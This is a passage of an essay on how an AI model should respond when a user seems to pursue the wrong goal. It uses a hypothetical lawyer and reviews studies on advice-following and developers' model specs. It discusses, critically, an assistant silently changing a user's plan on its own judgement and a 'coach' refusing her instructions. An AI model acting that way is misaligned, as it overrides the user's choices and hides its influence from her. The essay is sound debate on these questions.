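If an adviser repeatedly tells someone that her wants aren't really hers, she may stop consulting them. She will then depend more on the adviser, and the claim that she doesn't know what she wants will become true. The essay rests on the therapist's experience and gives no figures for how often this happens. Sharma and colleagues found users who told Claude that they couldn't think for themselves, but the data can't show whether advice had caused this. Even a well-meaning assistant could have this effect. One reader of the essay points out that a partner who is sincerely curious about your choices can be hard to distinguish from one who makes you justify everything you enjoy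 and then criticises your reasons.

In the comments on *You are not too irrational to know your preferences*, other readers dispute the sharp line between wants and beliefs. One says that a smoker's desire for a cigarette combines a liking for the feeling with a false prediction that smoking now will be good. Another replies that the prediction is often true for the next ten minutes. A third points out that tastes change with what people do, so someone who keeps trying an odd flavour may come to love it. The essay's author accepts that wants develop over time and that false beliefs can feed them. That seems to let a model question the beliefs behind the lawyer's ambition, but not tell her that she doesn't feel it.

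The main reply to the complaint is that an assistant that says nothing also steers her. Suppose she asks for help with her promotion, and the model writes a good plan that fills her one free evening. The plan makes her friend easier to neglect, even though the model expressed no opinion about the friend. Carroll and colleagues argue that most systems that interact with people will affect their preferences whether or not anyone intends it, so ignoring the influence doesn't remove it. They define influence by comparing a system's behaviour with doing nothing, and they admit that "doing nothing" can be hard to define. It is especially hard to define for a chatbot that has just received a question.

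Asking the lawyer what she wants can also shape what she wants. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear the equivalent number who die. The lawyer's answer may likewise depend on which question the model asks, as answers did in the interviews about meaningful evenings. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers can't prevent AI from changing people's preferences over time, so they should try to govern how it does.

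This reply shows that the model can't avoid all influence, but not that every kind of influence is equally acceptable. Having to put some food at the front of the counter doesn't justify a cafeteria in hiding the cake. If the model writes the plan and mentions that it takes up her last free evening, the lawyer learns something she can check in her calendar, and she can say that she doesn't mind. If it writes a worse plan because it has privately concluded that she needs her friend, she can't object, because she doesn't know that anyone has made a judgement about her. In the second case the model has imposed its view on her, even if it is right about the friend and she is happier as a result.

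## What should a model say to a person who seems to be pursuing the wrong goal?

Suppose our lawyer asks an assistant to help her prepare for the next promotion round. In April she told it that friendship matters most to her, but the calendar she connected to it shows that she works late four evenings in five. The assistant has some reason to think she is pursuing the wrong goal, and it has to decide how to answer her request.

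### Six possible replies

The table lists six responses, roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

| Response | What the lawyer might read | What she needs to have agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Help as asked | "Here is a twelve-week plan that uses every weekday evening." | Only the request itself |
| Ask a question | "What do you hope will be different once you make partner?" | The request, as long as she can skip the question |
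| Point out a conflict | "This plan takes up your Thursdays. In April you wanted to keep them for your friend." | The use of her earlier remarks for this purpose |
| Report evidence | "There is some research on people who made a big change at work. Do you want to hear about it?" | The offer to tell her |
| Give an opinion | "I think this promotion will cost you more than it gives you." | Hearing its opinion, because she asked for it now or earlier |
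| Change the help silently | "Here is a plan," which leaves Thursdays free without mentioning it | Such changes in advance, since she can't agree to one she doesn't know about |

The order is only rough because wording matters a great deal. "Are you sure you want to lose another friend?" is a question, but it implies a harsher judgment than most opinions, and she would find it harder to answer than "I think you're making a mistake."

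A neutral question seems safe and may help, but this isn't guaranteed. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 3,793 British and American adults faced four scenarios designed to trigger well-known biases. One scenario tested the sunk cost bias, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. Participants got either no AI help, advice they could click for, advice that appeared automatically, or advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI could reduce bias, but the effect depended on the AI's design and on the bias. The researchers knew what the mistake was in each scenario. Nobody knows whether the lawyer is making a mistake about her promotion, so a model that asks her to reflect can't assume that she will come to agree with it.

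To point out a conflict, the assistant has to use information that she may have given it for another reason. She probably connected her calendar to avoid double bookings, not to have the assistant assess her friendships. A developer could ask her once whether the assistant may bring up old remarks when they are relevant to a new request. Without that permission, the assistant could still mention a conflict between two things she says in the same conversation. In either case, it should leave open which side is wrong, because there may be an explanation it doesn't know about, such as her friend having moved to Lisbon in June.

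A model should take more care with evidence about other people than is usual in conversation. If the model mentions that people in Levitt's coin-toss study were happier when the coin favoured a change, it should add that they were already undecided. The lawyer has asked for a promotion plan and given no sign of being undecided, so the finding may not apply to her.

The assistant could legitimately change the plan without telling her if she had authorised it to. On a Sunday, she might ask it to keep her Thursdays free in every plan and not to discuss it with her, because she knows she would argue. That would be unusual, but it would be her own arrangement, as it was for the employees who committed their future pay rises to their pensions. Without her permission, the assistant would be imposing its view on her, as we saw in the previous section.

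### From most people to one person

Even if many people in someone's position pursue goals that do not fulfil what they really want, a model would still have a weak basis for telling that person that she is one of them.

In an invented example, 30 percent of an assistant's users are misdirected, and the assistant detects them with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. This means that it flags 80 percent of the misdirected users and correctly leaves alone 80 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 users, we would get:

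| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Not misdirected | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Of the 380 people the model flags out of 1,000, only 240 (63 percent) are pursuing the wrong goal. If it told all 380 that they were, it would be wrong about 140 of them. The assumed accuracy is also generous, since nobody has measured how well a model can detect mistaken goals.

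The result depends heavily on how common misdirected pursuit is. If *p* is the share of users who are misdirected, the share of correct flags is

0.8*p* ÷ (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)).

This gives 31 percent if *p* is 10 percent, and 86 percent if *p* is 60 percent. So someone who believes that most people pursue the wrong goals will trust the flags much more than someone who doesn't, and the available research doesn't settle who is right. Even if *p* were 60 percent, a model that gave everyone the same warning without any detection would be wrong about 400 of every 1,000 people.

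It is also unclear which *p* applies to the lawyer. She is one of the lawyers who work late, but also one of the people who feel best alone with a difficult brief, and the share who are misdirected may be very different in the two groups. A model that picks the group with the higher share has made a choice that the statistics don't justify.

The same 63 percent chance that she is misdirected can justify some responses but not others. Suppose a remark does one unit of good if she is misdirected and *c* units of harm if she isn't. On average, it helps if 0.63 is greater than 0.37*c*, so *c* has to be below about 1.7. An unnecessary question takes a few seconds of her time, so its *c* is tiny. But if an adviser she trusts wrongly tells her that she is pursuing the wrong goal, she could give up something she loves, and *c* could be far above 1.7.

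Asking also gives the model better evidence. Suppose it asks everyone it has flagged whether the lost evenings bother them, and 70 percent of the misdirected users say yes, compared with 20 percent of the others. Then 168 misdirected users and 28 others say yes, so someone who says yes has an 86 percent chance of being misdirected. For someone who says no, the chance is 39 percent. These numbers are invented too, but they show how much the model could learn from one honest answer. Her answer also matters because the standard is supposed to be hers.

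If she uses the assistant every week, a further problem arises. Suppose it makes a fresh judgement in each of ten conversations and its errors are independent. Then 89 percent of the users who are doing fine will be flagged at least once. Real errors would probably recur with the same users, so the figure would be lower, but a model that speaks up whenever its suspicion crosses some threshold will still eventually question many people whose goals are fine. It would do better to keep track of what she has already told it. If she said in May that she had thought about the Thursdays and didn't mind, it shouldn't ask again in June.

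### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and plays a large part in their training. Anthropic warns that the models may not always behave that way.

For any request, Anthropic wants Claude to consider what the person immediately wants, what she is ultimately trying to achieve, and which unstated standards she expects a reply to meet. Claude should also respect her right to make decisions about her own life and give weight to her long-term flourishing. If a programmer asks for help with one bug, for example, Claude should point out any others it notices, because the programmer presumably wants the whole program to work, though it need not fix them. Similarly, Claude could tell the lawyer that the plan uses up her Thursdays, but it shouldn't change the plan to free them without telling her.

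Anthropic wants Claude to care about users "without being paternalistic or dishonest", and warns it not to assume too much about what they "really" want. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask. This is sensible, but it doesn't quite cover the lawyer, whose request for a promotion plan is clear. It is unclear whether she would still want one after thinking it over, and Claude has to judge for itself whether to raise that doubt.

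The company's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone who asks for code doesn't want to learn how to write it, relying on Claude is fine. The lawyer might be glad to let Claude format her documents for the rest of her career, but after some thought she may not want it to write her apologies each time she cancels dinner. The test is good for such cases, but it shares a weakness with other standards based on reflection, because her answer may depend on whom she talks to first.

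To avoid imposing its own idea of a good life, Claude can draw on what Anthropic calls humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life. By this standard, flattery and encouraging isolation are corrosive, moralising is disrespectful, and being honest, supporting a person's growth and encouraging "genuine connection" show real care. Most people would accept this list, but it still favours the lawyer's friend over her brief, because it mentions connection but not devotion to difficult work, though "growth" might include that.

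A company that builds a product on Claude can also restrict what Claude discusses. Anthropic gives "Don't discuss emotionally difficult topics with people, even if requested" as an example of an instruction Claude should follow, because a business could have a good reason for it and the potential for harm is low. So if the lawyer uses an assistant that her firm provides, the firm could stop it from discussing her friendships while it still helps her work late. Its silence about them wouldn't mean that it saw no problem.

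The 2025 versions of OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, put more emphasis on the danger of steering users. The assistant must not steer them in pursuit of its own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. This rules out silently altering a plan. But OpenAI also wants the assistant to speak up when a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's long-term goals, while remembering that it usually knows little about those goals and that the decision is the user's. When users ask for criticism of their ideas, the assistant should give firm feedback, not just praise.

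The two sets of rules would probably lead to similar replies to the lawyer, who has said friendship matters most to her. The replies may differ more for a colleague who works the same hours and has never mentioned a friend. Anthropic's concern for flourishing still gives Claude some reason to wonder about him. OpenAI's rule about long-term goals gives its assistant less reason to, because he hasn't named a goal that his work conflicts with. But OpenAI added rules in October 2025 against encouraging isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant, so its position also includes some view of what is good for people.

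Neither company gives its models a rule such as "always mention friends and family when someone works late". Anthropic mostly avoids such rules because of what a model might learn from them. It says that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that wasn't in the person's interest, it might come to treat covering itself as more important than helping. A model that warned every busy lawyer about work-life balance could go wrong in the same way. Anthropic accepts that relying on judgement instead makes it harder for outsiders to predict and check what the model will do.

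### What people do with the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether people act on personal advice from a chatbot and whether they feel better afterwards. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about their hobbies or interests.

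Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5 percent of those who had talked about hobbies, where the chatbot also made suggestions. "Following advice" therefore probably includes some very easy things. But people weren't noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher. More than 60 percent followed advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was.

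The advice had no lasting benefit that the researchers could detect. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups were about the same. People who followed advice reported larger improvements than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and start to feel better for other reasons.

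山下 (2026) reports in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*, an article for the Japanese outlet ITmedia, that the paper's newest version is considerably larger, covering 6,474 British adults and adding Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. Between 75 and 79 percent of those who discussed a problem followed the advice, compared with 55.4 percent of the hobby group, and there was again no meaningful lasting gain in well-being. *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), on the Japanese personal website ぱふぅ家のホームページ, dates this version to 26 August 2026 and calls it the preprint's fourth. It also reports that people followed advice about work in 61 percent of cases, less often than advice about health or relationships.

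The trial doesn't show that the advice was useless. A single 20-minute conversation is unlikely to change someone's general well-being weeks later, and good career advice may take years to help. The trial also can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better or worse than talking to a friend or to nobody, because it had no groups that did either. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies, which an ordinary chatbot might have given, and they relied on participants to report whether they had followed the advice.

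The results still matter for what a model should say to the lawyer. If three in four people follow a chatbot's advice, and almost as readily when the stakes are high, a developer can't excuse careless advice by saying that users will treat it as one view among many. Anthropic wants people to leave conversations with Claude "feeling better off". In this trial, only the people who had talked about their hobbies felt better straight afterwards, so a developer who measured success at the end of the conversation would wrongly conclude that the model should steer people towards subjects like hobbies.

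People were slightly more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice when it had details about them (77.7 percent, compared with 73.6 percent when it didn't), and they had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up. But they did no better than the hobby group, so the details may only have reduced the discomfort of talking about a problem.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied personal information over a longer period. In this Google DeepMind experiment, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One chatbot had no information about them from earlier sessions, a second had summaries of their previous conversations, and a third had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

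Most of the changes happened with all three chatbots. Over the five days, people felt closer to the chatbot, found it more useful and competent, and became more willing to act on its advice. After the study, they found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI. Much of a chatbot's influence may therefore come from regular use, whether or not it remembers the user.

After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The gap narrowed over the following days, especially for the chatbot that had the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know you too early can feel intrusive, which would be a reason not to confront the lawyer with her calendar in her first week. They acknowledge in a footnote that the instructions on how to personalise, which both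 chatbots had, may have put people off instead. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember in the first session, so those instructions were all it shared with the questionnaire-based one.

The rate at which people revealed personal details also grew faster with the chatbot that had a memory, although they didn't report sharing more than the other participants did. This result was exploratory, but it matters for consent. If the lawyer doesn't notice how much she has told an assistant over the months, the permission she gave at the start may not cover what it can now say about her.

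Akbulut and colleagues report that after five days with the ordinary chatbot or the one with a memory, participants were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had the questionnaire didn't show the same decline for friends and experts, though only the difference for experts was statistically significant. The researchers guess that an assistant that works from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so we can't be sure that the chatbots caused the decline. If they did, an assistant could recommend that the lawyer see her friend while making her less comfortable asking that friend for advice.

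During a two-day pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes made conversations more emotional than they needed to be, so the researchers rewrote its instructions. A model that points out a conflict in the lawyer's life could easily do the same. For example, it could say "you're abandoning her" instead of "you've cancelled three times", replacing a fact she can check with drama she didn't bring to the conversation.

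### Training for a good life

Some researchers think developers should go further and train models to make people's lives better. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that providers should offer at least one widely available mode optimised for long-term well-being instead of users' immediate approval. People would have to opt in. The developer would measure delayed outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards the user's goals, and use them in training.

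They propose letting the user choose a role for the assistant. A "concierge" does what she asks, a "collaborator" thinks with her, and a "coach" challenges her when it matters. If the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, for example by citing a goal she has stated, and she can overrule it. The proposal fits the six responses well. By picking the coach, the lawyer would consent in advance to hearing an opinion that would be presumptuous from a concierge.

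Anderson and colleagues compare the assistant to therapists, mentors, and a parent who won't give in to every request for candy. The parent is a poor example because a child can't choose or overrule her parents, and critics of paternalism object to treating adults that way. A mentor is a much better comparison because the lawyer can choose one, ask for frankness, and find another if she tires of the advice.

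In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue more broadly that developers should also train models to support human flourishing. They think safety research mostly focuses on what models should avoid, much as psychology long concentrated on illness. A model that aims at something good might avoid flattery without a separate rule against it. They support their proposal partly with evidence that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms, which is suggestive but weak evidence about language models.

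They warn that a system meant to promote flourishing can become paternalistic, with hidden assumptions about values that push people towards a narrow set of them in the name of kindness. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". Under consented guidance, the lawyer authorises a system to help bring her evenings into line with her own higher goals, while under technocratic imposition somebody else sets those goals. People who want an assistant that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

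They also compare AI guidance to advice from a doctor or lawyer, which leaves the final choice to the client. Our lawyer probably gives this kind of advice at work. She may tell a client that suing his brother is a bad idea, then follow his instructions if he still wants to sue. But he hired her for her knowledge of the law, and she can cite cases to support her advice, whereas no adviser has comparable expertise in whether she should become a partner.

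A model is much less open to the charge of paternalism if it gives the person a choice, states its reasons and lets her overrule it. Advice that she asked for, with reasons she can inspect, would not be paternalistic.

 The safeguards leave some gaps, though.

One problem is that a user can consent only to choices she gets to make. Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to select training text that supports flourishing, using filters that can distinguish politeness from moral depth. Somebody has to decide what counts as moral depth before the lawyer is offered any roles, so her concierge and her coach would share the values behind that decision. The team wants these base models to reflect many traditions and wants communities to adapt them further. That would help, but the lawyer still couldn't opt out of the original selection of training text.

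Another gap is what flourishing means. Laukkonen and colleagues don't want to choose between theories based on happiness, desires, objective goods and the exercise of virtue, and suggest that these support one another. They often do, but they may not in the lawyer's case, since she could be happiest with her brief while a list of objective goods favours her friend. Respecting every theory therefore doesn't settle whether a coach should say anything to her on Thursday.

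Regret is a better target than immediate approval, but a coach could also reduce the lawyer's regret by convincing her that she never cared much about her friend. Developers would therefore have to judge the results by her original standards as well as her later ones. They would also have to wait for those results. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that delayed outcomes are rare and noisy compared with ratings, and that when someone's life improves after months of conversations, it is hard to tell which reply helped.

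There is little evidence yet that systems designed for well-being achieve much. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, with university students. Compared with the control group, students who had the app became slightly less lonely and had a slightly stronger sense of belonging, with standardised effects of only 0.03 and 0.04. A few students may have benefited more than these averages suggest, and the analysis included students who hardly used the app, but these results don't justify overruling anyone for their own good.

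We also don't know how many people would choose a coach. As we saw earlier, people rated a flattering chatbot more highly and were more willing to return to it. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior researcher, said in a news release quoted by HealthDay that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. Anderson and colleagues point out that users have complained about assistants that were too affirming, and complained again when an assistant became cold. These may have been different users, or the same people may want honesty without coldness. Either way, one personality is unlikely to satisfy everybody.

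A choice of roles could accommodate both groups, but the lawyer may want different roles on different days. Suppose she picks the coach on Sunday, and at six on Thursday she tells it to be quiet and finish the plan. Refusing would take away her power to overrule it, but if it always gave in without comment, her choice on Sunday would achieve nothing. It could remind her once that she had asked it to protect Thursdays, and then finish the plan. If she wants more resistance, she can ask for it in advance, perhaps by having the coach wait ten minutes before it obeys.
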